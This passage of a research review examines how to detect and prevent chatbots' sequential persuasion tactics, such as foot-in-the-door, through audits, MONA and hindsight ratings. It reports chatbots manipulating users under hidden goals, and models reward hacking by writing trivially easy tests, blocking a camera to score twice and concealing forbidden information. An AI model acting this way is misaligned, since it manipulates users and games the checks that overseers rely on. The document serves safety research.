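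Labeling the request in a message is probably easier than labeling the tactic it belongs to. Two people can disagree about whether "Would you sign our petition?" is foot-in-the-door, but they will rarely disagree that it is a request for a signature. A program can then use these labels to find every conversation in which a request for money follows one for a signature.

### Tactics early and late in a conversation

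The CogManip benchmark by Yue and colleagues records both when manipulation happens and how much there is. Its 1,000 scenarios are split equally among emotional support, decisions with unclear rules, civic issues, shopping and life planning. A language model generated most of them from a few handwritten examples, and the researchers screened the results by hand. They then ran each scenario with 13 models, producing 13,000 four-turn conversations.

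In early turns, the models tended to blur definitions, agree with users' mistakes and blame problems on the user's attitude. Invented facts, false authority and "feint and bait" were most common in the middle turns. Emotional blackmail and attempts to create dependence came mainly towards the end. Yue and colleagues interpret this as a staged process in which a model first controls how the user sees the issue and later applies emotional pressure.

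The timing data don't establish that interpretation, because the averages would look the same if half of the conversations had only an early strategy and the other half had only a late one. To show a staged process, the researchers would have to find the strategies in sequence within the same conversations. CogManip also has no label for foot-in-the-door.

The benchmark is even weaker evidence about ordinary use. Yue and colleagues describe some of the manipulation as spontaneous, but their standard prompt gave the tested model a "hidden KPI" (a target to pursue) and a description of the user's weaknesses, and told it never to mention the target. Another model played the user and was told to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the chatbot hit a weakness, so the researchers partly determined how easily the simulated users gave in.

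The prompt made a large difference for at least one model. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for creating dependence fell by 1.41 points out of 10. The score rose by 0.70 when they told it to prioritize a particular outcome, such as keeping the user talking. The same prompt changes had almost no effect on how well simulated users resisted GPT-5.4.

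The scores are also uncertain. A language model judged each conversation and could read the tested model's private reasoning, which an outside auditor usually can't see. The judge's instructions discouraged scores of zero. After the researchers adjusted for how strict each human annotator was, the judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.459.

### Chatbots with hidden goals and real users

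Two studies from 2026 tested chatbots with hidden goals on real people. Both measured changes in belief, so they show how well text reveals influence in general, but not whether a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly steered them towards something beneficial or something harmful, such as risky investments. People rated how true they thought a related statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the chat.

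The researchers then scored the conversations with prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation and persuasion. Eight of the nine scores were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137 with belief change. The prompts may still have detected manipulative language correctly, because such language doesn't always change people's minds and subtle steering can do so without it.

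Asking language models to predict the change directly worked better. Four models predicted a person's later rating from the transcript and the first rating, and their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Some of this correlation may come from the first rating alone, since someone who starts near 100 has little room to move up. Even the best model's typical error was large, at about 20 points, compared with a standard deviation of about 22 points for the real changes.

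*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports a more direct test of identifying tactics from text. Two of the researchers labeled 100 replies from a manipulative chatbot. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was between 0.352 and 0.486. A language model classifier hardly agreed with them on the same replies, with kappas from 0.010 to 0.106. The researchers judged the classifier unreliable and had the chatbot record its planned tactic before writing each reply.

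They used these records to warn people during the chat. Of 488 people who asked the chatbot for advice, about half saw notices that named its tactics and hidden goals. The beliefs of people who saw the notices moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than everyone else's. This is good evidence that accurate warnings can help, but a company that has only the text of a chat would have to rely on the kind of classifier that failed in the pilot.

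Transcripts from this chatbot would also be a poor source of natural sequences. Its instructions limited it to one tactic per reply and three uses of each tactic, so the order of its tactics partly reflects those rules.

### Testing whether the order is more than chance

The simplest way to study order is to count transitions, meaning how often one kind of message follows another. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 conversations with a charity chatbot. In 300 of them, the chatbot asks for a signature at turn two. It asks for money at turn four in 30% of those conversations (90 of 300), compared with 20% of all conversations (200 of 1,000).

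Moore and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they found that chatbots were 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest in the three messages after a user did. But a ratio like this doesn't isolate the effect of the user's message, because in a conversation that is romantic throughout, nearly every romantic message is soon followed by another.

A shuffled-order test estimates how often a pattern would appear if order didn't matter. Suppose 200 conversations each contain one request for a signature and one for money. If a program repeatedly shuffles the turns within each conversation, the signature request will usually come first in about 100 conversations, and rarely in more than 115. If it came first in 130 of the original transcripts, the order is very unlikely to be due to chance.

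Harmless conversations also have an order, which a within-conversation shuffle would flag too. In the chats that Wang and colleagues collected, persuaders' questions about whether people had heard of the charity came mostly in the first three turns, and their explanations of how to donate came later.

A better version swaps labels between conversations but keeps each label at its original turn. In the 1,000 charity conversations, the program would randomly reassign the 300 turn-two signature requests and leave the 200 turn-four money requests in place. By chance, about 60 conversations would then contain both, usually between 49 and 71. The real number was 90, so the two requests tend to occur together. The auditor should swap labels only among conversations on similar topics. Otherwise, the requests may occur together just because people who ask about stray dogs get both and people who ask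 about opening hours get neither.

Moore and colleagues also used regression to predict the logarithm of the number of messages still to come after each message, based on whether the message had a certain label and on its relative position in the conversation. They found that conversations continued more than twice as long after expressions of romantic interest.

If relative position means the share of the conversation already over, this method has a serious weakness. Suppose a romantic message comes halfway through a 100-message conversation and an ordinary one comes halfway through a 20-message conversation. The romantic message has about 50 messages after it and the ordinary one about 10, but the first conversation was already five times as long by that point. The regression would count the difference as an effect of the romantic message, when it may only show that longer conversations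 contain more romance. It would be fairer to take all conversations that reached message 10 and compare how long they continued when that message was labeled romantic and when it wasn't.

The number of messages can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because all of them come from only 19 people, and messages from the same person are not independent. Moore and colleagues accounted for this in their margins of error.

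### Inferring what a chatbot tends to do

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behavior. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, applied it to about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1 and the companion services Character.AI and Replika. A language model sorted each user message into one of five categories, such as distress or asking for help, and each reply into one of seven, such as advice or a follow-up question.

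The researchers first estimated how likely each kind of user message was to follow each kind of reply. They then looked for rewards that would lead a chatbot to behave like the chatbots in the transcripts, assuming that it usually, but not always, picks replies with a high long-run value. The fitted model gives the probability of each kind of reply to each kind of message.

When people expressed emotional distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely to give advice than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika. In a study where 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks, its probability of responding to distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 points a week. The mix of user messages stayed about the same, so this doesn't seem to be because people brought different problems.

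This is useful for finding slow changes that no single transcript would show. In its current form, it can't identify a sequential tactic, because the fitted chatbot responds only to the category of the latest message. It would treat "Sure, sounds good" the same way whether or not the person had signed a petition five minutes earlier. Chu and colleagues found that a simpler model that also used the chatbot's previous reply predicted new conversations better than any model that didn't. Earlier replies therefore contain relevant information, though this could come from ordinary habits like asking several questions in a row.

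Even if an auditor added "has agreed to a small request" to the categories, the inferred reward wouldn't show whether the chatbot asks for signatures in order to get donations. Either a high reward for later donations or a high reward for the signature request itself could explain the request. If the reward for each reply is the logarithm of how often the chatbot gives it, the model reproduces the chatbot's behavior exactly, with no benefit from later turns. Chu and colleagues say their method can't recover what a company trained its chatbot to do.

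### People who say yes may have been willing anyway

These methods can all show that two requests occur together, but not that the first makes people more likely to accept the second, because people who agree to small requests may be more generous, more interested or less busy than people who refuse.

In the earlier example where signing a petition changed nobody's mind, 52.5% of the people who signed would donate, and none of the people who refused would. In the logs, signing would appear to have a very large effect on donations, but just as many people would have donated if the chatbot had never mentioned the petition.

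The fundraising chats show how this can happen with real data. Petrova and colleagues found that people responded more warmly than average after foot-in-the-door turns. The odds of a donation were also 1.41 times as high when the persuader used any strategy from a wider group that included foot-in-the-door and appeals to consistency. This link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how positive and interested the other person seemed during the chat. Persuaders may simply have used these strategies on people who already sounded willing.

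However, adjusting for warmth can also hide a real effect. If a small request makes someone warmer towards the charity, and that warmth leads them to donate, the adjustment removes part of what the tactic did. Adjusting only for what people said before the small request would be safer, but a first message like "I'd like to help stray dogs, but money is tight" is weak evidence of how willing they are to donate.

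The same problem can make a tactic look worse than it is. In these chats, 45.9% of people donated when the persuader first tried to make them feel guilty early, but only 15.6% did when the persuader first tried it late. Guilt-tripping people late in a chat may put them off, but persuaders may also turn to guilt after everything else has failed.

### Replaying a conversation without the small request

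The best remedy is to decide at random who gets the small request. When the chatbot is about to ask for a signature, software can give that reply a 50% chance of being sent and otherwise send a plain answer. The two groups will then have about the same share of willing people. Researchers should compare everyone in both groups, including people who refuse to sign, because dropping them would leave a larger share of willing people in the group that got the request.

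They also have to control what the chatbot does next. Suppose 40% of people would donate if asked, whether or not they had signed. If the chatbot asks 50% of the first group for money but only 10% of the second, then 20% of the first group donates and 4% of the second. The petition appears to make donations five times as common, even though it only changed how often the chatbot asked. To measure the petition's effect on people, the chatbot should make the same $20 request at the same point in both groups.

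If the replacement is shorter or less friendly than the petition reply, a difference in donations could come from rapport. A good replacement might ask which dogs the person likes best. That takes about as long to answer but doesn't commit them to anything.

Researchers should count the money people donate rather than the money they promise. In the chats that Wang and colleagues labeled, 88 people who had agreed to donate gave nothing, and 22 gave less than they had promised.

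A saved transcript can't show how a real person would have responded to a different message. But researchers can still edit it to answer two other questions:

| What researchers vary | What they record | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Whether real people get the small request, with the same target request later | Donations | Whether the small request makes people more likely to give |
| Whether a saved transcript contains the small request and the person's yes | The chatbot's next reply | Whether the chatbot asks for money because the person agreed |
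| The same edit, followed by a fixed target request | Ratings from human raters or a reward model | Whether an earlier yes raises the rating of the target request |

The edited transcripts have to make sense. If the person's next message still says "I've signed it", the chatbot may ask for money because of that sentence. Including versions in which the person refuses to sign also helps show whether the chatbot asks for $20 only when the person agrees.

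### Comparing a model before and after training

Replays can show what a chatbot does and how people respond, but not where the behavior came from. To find that out, researchers can run the same tests on checkpoints from before and after preference optimization.

Researchers should measure each step separately. In the earlier example of short-sighted training, small requests became rarer but the full sequence became twice as common, so someone who counted only small requests would wrongly conclude that training had reduced the tactic.

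Giving both checkpoints the same history makes the comparison fairer and takes far fewer samples. If each one holds its own conversations, the later checkpoint may ask for money more often only because its earlier replies led to different conversations. In that example, it would also take about 2,300 conversations per checkpoint to detect the full sequence rising from 1% to 2% of conversations. If both checkpoints instead continue transcripts in which someone has just agreed to a small request, about 140 replies from each are enough to detect the rise in target requests from 5% to 15%.

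If two checkpoints differ, ratings may not be the cause, because developers often change several things in the same stage of training. Comparing a series of checkpoints can help narrow down the cause. If the sequence becomes common only after the developer adds thumbs-up ratings to the reward, those ratings are a likely cause. Training another copy without them would be a stronger test.

### How many people a test needs

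Researchers commonly plan an experiment to have 80% power at a 5% significance level. This means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. To compare two acceptance rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

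The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| Accept after a small request | Accept without one | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 52.8% | 22.2% | 36 |
| 57% | 40% | 132 |
| 49% | 40% | 475 |
| 30% | 22% | about 470 |

The first row uses the rates from Freedman and Fraser's first experiment, and the next two cover the range in the meta-analyses.

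These numbers apply only if everyone hears the target request. If half of the people in each group leave before then, rates of 30% and 22% fall to 15% and 11%, and the test needs about 1,100 people per group. Excluding the people who quit could bias the comparison, because the small request may itself have driven some of them away.

Rare behavior takes more conversations to study. If the chatbot asks for a signature in only 2% of conversations, researchers who wait for it to happen naturally will need about 47,000 conversations to get 940 random assignments. They should also randomize by person when the chatbot remembers earlier sessions, because a signature from one session carries over to later ones.

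### An audit, step by step

An auditor with access to transcripts and to the model could combine these methods as follows.

1. Before reading any transcripts, write down the target request and the earlier moves that might prepare for it. For a charity, these could be a $20 donation and any request that costs nothing.
2. Take a random sample of users and label what each chatbot message asks for and whether the person agrees. Have two people label some of the same conversations separately, and drop any label on which they often disagree.
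3. Count how often the target request follows a yes, a no, and no small request at all. Compare the counts with what label swaps between similar conversations would produce.
4. Edit the small request and the person's answer out of some transcripts, and see whether the model still makes the target request.
5. Give the same histories to checkpoints from before and after preference optimization.
6. Recruit people who agree to take part in a study of persuasion, randomize the small request, and make the same target request to everyone. Record what they pay, and explain the purpose afterwards.
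7. Describe the sequence and its measured effect to people who haven't been through it, and ask whether they would object. Without this step, the audit could mistake good step-by-step help for a tactic.

The first five steps take far fewer resources than the sixth, and they can show whether it is worth doing. If the model asks for money equally often whether or not someone has signed, it isn't using the signature to decide whom to ask. But signing could still make people more likely to give, so a model that asks nearly everyone both to sign and to give should still go through the sixth step.

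An outside auditor without access to the model can do only the second and third steps on existing transcripts, plus the sixth if the company's terms allow it. With these steps, the auditor can find a suspicious pattern and test its effect on people, but can't trace the pattern to the ratings.

### What simulated users can't establish

Language models can play the user in thousands of conversations overnight, so they are useful for studying the chatbot's own behavior. If a chatbot asks for $20 mainly after a simulated user signs a petition, that is evidence about how the chatbot behaves, provided the simulated messages resemble what people write.

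Tests with simulated users can't show that signing makes people more willing to give. A simulator may follow an explicit instruction to waver, as in CogManip, or imitate descriptions of the foot-in-the-door effect in its training text. Running more conversations only gives a more precise estimate of how the simulator behaves.

The predictions that Shen and colleagues collected roughly indicate how far off a simulator could be. On average, Llama-3.1-70B overestimated how far people would move towards the statement by 2.8 points out of 100, while GPT-4o underestimated it by 1.3. All four models did worst when the chatbot used personal information to steer people towards something beneficial, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that subtler influence is harder to predict. If so, simulated users will be least reliable for tactics in which each message looks harmless.

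Simulated users also can't show how many people would close the window when the chatbot asked for money, or regret the donation a month later. A reasonable compromise is to use simulated users to find the most suspicious sequence, then test it on about 940 real people, enough to detect a rise in the donation rate from 22% to 30%.

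## Optimizing one step at a time with forward-looking approval

A developer could try to avoid rewarding sequential tactics during training, instead of looking for them in a finished chatbot. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that aims to do this, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training credits each action only with its own reward, but that reward includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later.

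The method targets multi-step reward hacking, which by the paper's definition takes at least two steps that are necessary together but not enough individually. The two-turn example has this structure. With no discounting, the four possible conversations have these returns:

| Turn one | Then ask for nothing | Then make the target request |
|---|---|---|
| Small request | 1.150 | 1.270 |
| Plain answer | 1.200 | 1.105 |

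Each request by itself does worse than a plain answer with no request. Only the two together do better.

### Two sources of foresight

Given a history *h*ₜ, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the reply *a* with the highest reward now plus expected rewards later. MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's approval:

$$\text{Ordinary:}\quad \max_a \; r(h_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

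$$\text{MONA:}\quad \max_a \; r^I(h_t,a) + r^A(h_t,a)$$

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the approval, an estimate of how much the reply improves what can happen next. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or another language model.

Ordinary multi-turn training and MONA both take the future into account. In ordinary multi-turn training, the model learns from the rewards that later turns produced, so it can find a strategy that nobody foresaw. MONA only rewards plans that the overseer judges to be good in advance. Standard single-reply training is already short-sighted in the same way as MONA, since its discount factor across turns is 0. MONA adds the overseer's forecast, which must not depend on what happened after the action.

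Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal over the whole task. Short-sighted training therefore needn't make a model useless. But in the two-turn example, an overseer who perfectly predicted later ratings would teach the tactic, so the overseer has to forecast what will be good for the person, which may differ from what will earn high ratings.

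### Which later events the model has a reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues analyze the method with a concept from *Agent Incentives* (2021), a paper on causal diagrams. In these diagrams, arrows run from each event to the events it affects. An agent can have an incentive to control an event only if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through that event, to a reward that counts for the decision.

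The theorem in *MONA* shows that an agent taking an action under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control every state and reward from then until the end of the episode. Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to control only the next state, the immediate reward and the approval.

In the charity exchange, the petition reply leads the person to sign, which makes them more willing to accept the $20 request, and their acceptance leads to a high rating. Ordinary training counts that rating towards the petition reply. MONA doesn't, so the reply gains nothing from making the person more willing.

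A system can still influence people when it has no incentive to. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) tests a related method in the recommender simulation that Krueger and colleagues built. Without an incentive to change users' tastes, the recommender changed them more slowly. It still changed them because an accurate recommender often shows people the same topic. Similarly, signing a petition could make someone more willing to donate even if training never rewarded the chatbot for that effect.

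### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the main coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed, and it counted ten times as much as the score for the tests themselves. The model could therefore cheat by writing tests that were correct but very easy.

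Farquhar and colleagues trained the model on 649 problems, with ten runs of each method. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training credited the test-writing step with the score the code later received. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model cheated openly. On one list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a function that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a function that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

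The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. This makes the experiment less natural, but it is still good evidence about credit assignment, because the two methods differed in nothing else. An easy test is also a fair comparison to a petition request, since both look acceptable when judged alone.

In another experiment, on loan decisions, ordinary training, but not MONA, taught a model to hide in its summaries information it wasn't supposed to use, and then to act on that information.

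The third experiment used a grid of 16 squares, where an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per move. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so the agent was meant to score once. But it could block the camera with a box first and then score with both boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the data that Google DeepMind released:

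| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These figures confirm the original result using the original data, so they aren't an independent replication. The approval also came from a policy that always behaved as intended, which is about as good as an overseer can be.

When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with an agent that always cheated, it learned to stop. MONA might therefore also help when a chat model has picked up a persuasion script from human text, provided the overseer scores the script's steps below the alternatives. Letting the agent optimize over more steps made cheating more common. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, the agent could look further ahead before it started to cheat. Foot-in-the-door requires little lookahead by comparison, because looking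 one turn ahead can be enough for a model to benefit from it.

### When approval waits for the outcome

Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step reward hacking returned in the loan task when the approval for a summary depended on the decision it led to. They were testing the idea that an overseer might judge an action better after seeing its results. They had a frozen model, one that no longer learned, make the decision after each summary, and they used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The model in training still got credit for only one step and had no later step of its own to prepare for, but it learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen model.

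A charity could make the same mistake by having a fixed script ask everyone for $20 at turn two and using the rating of that request as the approval for turn one. Each update would still optimize only one step, but the approval would already include the later payoff. The small request would score 0.60 + 0.670 = 1.27, and the plain answer 0.65 + 0.455 = 1.105. The small request would lead by 0.165, compared with 0.07 in ordinary training, because the script also asks people who have had no preparation.

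Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Applied to the petition reply, they look like this:

| How the overseer produces approval | When the petition reply gains from a later donation |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would continue the conversation themselves | If they would ask for money next |
| Predicts how useful the reply is if the chatbot continues | If they expect a donation request and approve of it |
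| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | If the predictor works out that signers give more |
| Continues the conversation themselves, in a simulator or for real | If the signature leads to a donation, even if they don't notice why |
| Lets the chatbot continue in a simulator | If simulated signers give more |
| Lets the chatbot continue for real and observes the result | If real signers give more |

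Wu and colleagues' method, which scores a reply by simulating the next few turns, is closest to the fifth row. Farquhar and colleagues expect the kind of approval in the second row to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments.

The table separates forecasts from outcomes. A rater who reads the petition reply and guesses that it will help is forecasting, while outcomes are what the user does, such as signing, thanking the chatbot, donating or leaving. A thumbs-up can be either, depending on when the person gives it and what they have seen by then.

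Developers have good reasons to use users' reactions anyway. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, trained customer-service agents with a simulated user. Each turn earned +1 if the user then confirmed something, supplied requested information or ended the conversation satisfied, and −1 if the user challenged the agent, asked for clarification or changed their mind. Adding these scores to a reward for completing the whole task raised average success across nine sets of tasks from 34.7% to 40.6% for a smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a larger one.

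In the charity exchange, the user's "Sure, done" would probably earn the petition reply +1. That rewards getting a yes, but not the donation two messages later. The credit for the whole task is a bigger problem because it goes to every turn, so if the task were to get a donation, the petition reply would get credit for it too. The +1 for supplying information would also reward staged disclosure, since a chatbot could earn it each time someone answered a slightly more personal question. But Zhao and colleagues used tasks where the user wanted something done, such as changing a booking, so most of the questions probably served the user.

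*WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model that learns from users' next messages. An enthusiastic follow-up question counts in a reply's favor, while "Okay, next question" is usually neutral. Like a human forecaster, such a model scores a reply before the user answers, but it has learned from outcomes. If the people in its training data had already signed something, their later enthusiasm could come partly from having signed it.

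*Agent Incentives* suggests avoiding this problem in recommender systems by rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts for the user as they were before earlier recommendations changed them. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that developers commonly fit such models to past clicks, which can reintroduce the influence of those recommendations.

A chat version would score the $20 request by how likely the person would have been to accept it at the start. In the two-turn example, the $20 request would then always score less than not asking, so the small request would gain nothing, even at γ = 1. But the same rule would penalize the sleep coach, who after a week asks for something that people would have refused on the first day.

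### What an approver would have to notice

Suppose a rater compares the petition reply with a plain answer before the person responds. If the petition reply scores 0.60 by itself and the plain answer scores 0.65, the plain answer stays ahead unless the rater adds 0.05 or more to the petition reply for the donation that might follow. A rater who has never heard of foot-in-the-door has no reason to do that. MONA's main attraction is that it can remove the incentive for a tactic the overseer doesn't know about.

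If the petition reply scores 0.70 because it seems considerate, the rater has to subtract more than 0.05 for the plain answer to win. To know to do that, the rater has to know that the charity wants donations, that this chatbot tends to ask for one after a signature, and that signing makes the request harder to refuse. The rater also has to think that the person would object.

Even a rater who knows all this may have little reason to mark the reply down. If the $20 request follows only 5% of signature requests, each $20 request must do more than 1 point of harm, the full range of the rating scale, for the expected harm to exceed 0.05. If it follows half of them, more than 0.1 points of harm is enough. A careful rater could therefore be right to approve of the petition reply early in training.

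The $20 request is easier to catch because the rater can see the signature and ask whether the request would seem just as reasonable if the person hadn't signed. This person said money was tight, and the chatbot is using the signature as a reason to give. If raters score such requests below 0.55, the model will learn to stop making them, and the petition request will no longer lead to a request for money.

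Raters can't recognize other tactics from the conversation alone. To object to a low-ball, they need the price list so they can see that the chatbot left out the $2 processing fee when it first asked for $20. The budgeting chatbot's question about debt looks like good advice unless the rater knows that the company sells loans. Developers could give raters this information and a note on what the company hopes users will do.

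### What the method leaves in place

MONA does not address single-step reward hacking, such as sycophancy, an example Farquhar and colleagues give. The model still has an incentive to make the overseer think a reply is more useful than it is. How much this matters depends on the size of a step. If an agent can plan and send a series of five fundraising emails as one action, the whole tactic fits in one step, and the overseer has to judge the series.

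In one grid task from Çağatan and Zhao's *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent was supposed to complete laps of a track but earned points for stepping onto certain squares. GPT-5-mini, without any training on the task, stepped back and forth between two squares. In experiments with smaller models, reinforcement learning widened the gap between the reward and what the designers wanted, and more precise credit assignment didn't fix this. Çağatan and Zhao didn't test MONA, but it would face the same difficulty if its immediate reward were wrong and the approval didn't correct it.

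A model can also pursue a long plan that its reinforcement learning never rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this could happen if developers succeed in giving the model a character. A chatbot with the character of a keen fundraiser might use the foot-in-the-door tactic because such a person would. Short-sighted training also leaves open other routes to multi-step tactics, including choosing between versions of a model by how many users return.

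MONA may discard good plans because the overseer doesn't understand them. The researchers' example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In a chat, an overseer might mark down the algebra tutor for giving number puzzles to a pupil who had asked about algebra. The tutor could explain its reasons to the overseer first, but Farquhar and colleagues note that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

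It is also unclear how well MONA works with an ordinary overseer. Heath replaced the ideal approval in the grid task with two classifiers trained on examples. One estimated how likely a move was to belong to the intended behavior, and the other how likely it was to belong to cheating. The difference between the two estimates served as the approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

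Google DeepMind (2025) includes MONA in its safety plans as a way to keep AI systems' long-term planning understandable to humans. But Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for 2025 systems, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. A monitor can't be trusted to catch every case of sequential persuasion, given how often people and classifiers disagree about which tactic a message uses. Whether rare failures would be unacceptable depends on what the chatbot is asking people to do.

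## Rating conversations afterwards and penalizing tactics

MONA has an overseer judge each reply before anyone knows what it will lead to. A developer could instead have a judge read the whole conversation after it ends. That judge sees the petition, the signature and the $20 request together, so they can recognize a tactic that isn't visible in any single reply. But the score for the whole conversation is also used to train the petition reply. If the judge misses the tactic and likes the friendly ending, training rewards the petition reply for making that ending possible.

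In the two-turn example, the tactic earns a total of 1.27 and the plain answer 1.20. Suppose a judge of whole conversations gives the same totals but takes off 0.5 whenever they notice the tactic. The plain answer then scores higher on average if the judge notices the tactic more than about 14% of the time. If the chatbot asks for money only after a yes, the tactic earns more, and the judge has to notice it more than about 46% of the time. When each reply gets credit only for its own rating, the plain answer scores 0.05 higher even if nobody notices the tactic.

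The comparison changes if raters like the petition reply on its own. If it scores 0.70, single-reply training can teach the model to make both requests without anyone judging them together. A judge of whole conversations could stop the tactic if it noticed it about 34% of the time. Rating whole conversations therefore helps most when every step looks good separately, and is riskiest when the first step lowers the model's score, because single-reply training would have discouraged that step.

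### Choosing between two finished conversations

Shani and colleagues argue for comparing whole conversations, and one of their examples is a seller who asks too high a price. The request looks bad on its own but can be good as part of a strategy for raising the final price. This is close to door-in-the-face, so their method could reward a tactic that single-reply ratings would probably discourage.

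In one method, the model holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates which one a judge would prefer. The conversations can go differently, so comparing them can also show whether an outcome such as someone signing a petition is good.

Write *Q*ₜ(*h*,*a*) for the chance that a conversation continuing from reply *a* beats a new one by the current model πₜ, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. Each update then sets

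$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid h) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a \mid h)^{\alpha\eta}\; \pi_t(a \mid h)^{1-\alpha\eta}\; e^{\eta\, Q_t(h,a)}$$

Here η is the step size and α is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If conversations with the petition win 55% of comparisons and those with the plain answer win 45%, an update with η at 1 and α close to 0 multiplies the petition's odds by about 1.11. Shani and colleagues prove that these updates converge on a model that no other model beats more than half the time, after allowing for the drift penalty.

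They tested the method on simulated lessons between a teacher and a student, both played by small language models. Google's Gemini Ultra compared the finished lessons and preferred the new method to training on single-reply comparisons 72% of the time. A simpler version, which learned a reward model from whole lessons, beat the same single-reply baseline 55% of the time. The judge of single replies was already instructed to consider each reply's effect on the whole lesson, so this instruction wasn't enough to match the new method's results. Because Gemini also supplied the training comparisons, the experiment shows that the method can learn its judge's preferences, but not that people can judge long conversations well.

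In a second experiment, a car dealer tried to sell at the highest price, and the comparisons favored conversations with higher prices. The new method reached an average reward of 58.6, about the same as training directly on the price (58.4), while the reward-model version reached 53.2. Telling a model only which of two conversations went better can thus teach it to get more money out of a customer, though the price doesn't show how the dealer did it.

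Later work has mostly looked for easier ways to account for the whole conversation. Jiang and colleagues argue that collecting preferences between long conversations is often impractical. As an alternative to their own method, they tried KTO with one label per negotiation, based on whether it ended in agreement. This did better than short-sighted training when dividing camping supplies (0.54 to 0.46) but worse when selling an item (0.48 to 0.54). Training on a crude label for the whole conversation therefore doesn't always work better than training on a separate score for each reply.

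The reward that Wu and colleagues use for their simulated conversations doesn't target persuasion tactics. The main protection is that success depends on the user's own goal, such as a correct solution to a math problem. If a charity replaced that goal with a donation, the same method could reward the petition.

The trained model also asked more questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% before training. But it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

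### Showing raters the consequences

Even an evaluator who judges the whole conversation usually rates it before its consequences occur. In "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation" (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), evaluators see simulated consequences before they rate.

An ordinary rating depends on what the person expects to happen, and a chatbot can raise it by making them too optimistic. Hindsight replaces those expectations with a simulator's. If *U* is how well things turn out for the person, *s* is the true state of the world and *z* is their state of mind after the chat, the two ratings are roughly

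$$\text{Ordinary:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{person's beliefs}}\left[U(s,z)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{Hindsight:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{simulator}}\left[U(s,z)\right]$$

The simulator doesn't read the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by lying about a product. Even an inaccurate simulator has this advantage. The state of mind *z* stays in both formulas because it determines what the person does next.

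Liang and colleagues tested this with 200 people, half using one shopping chatbot and half using another. Participants had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, which counted as regret.

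| | Trained on ordinary ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A company that looked only at the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots.

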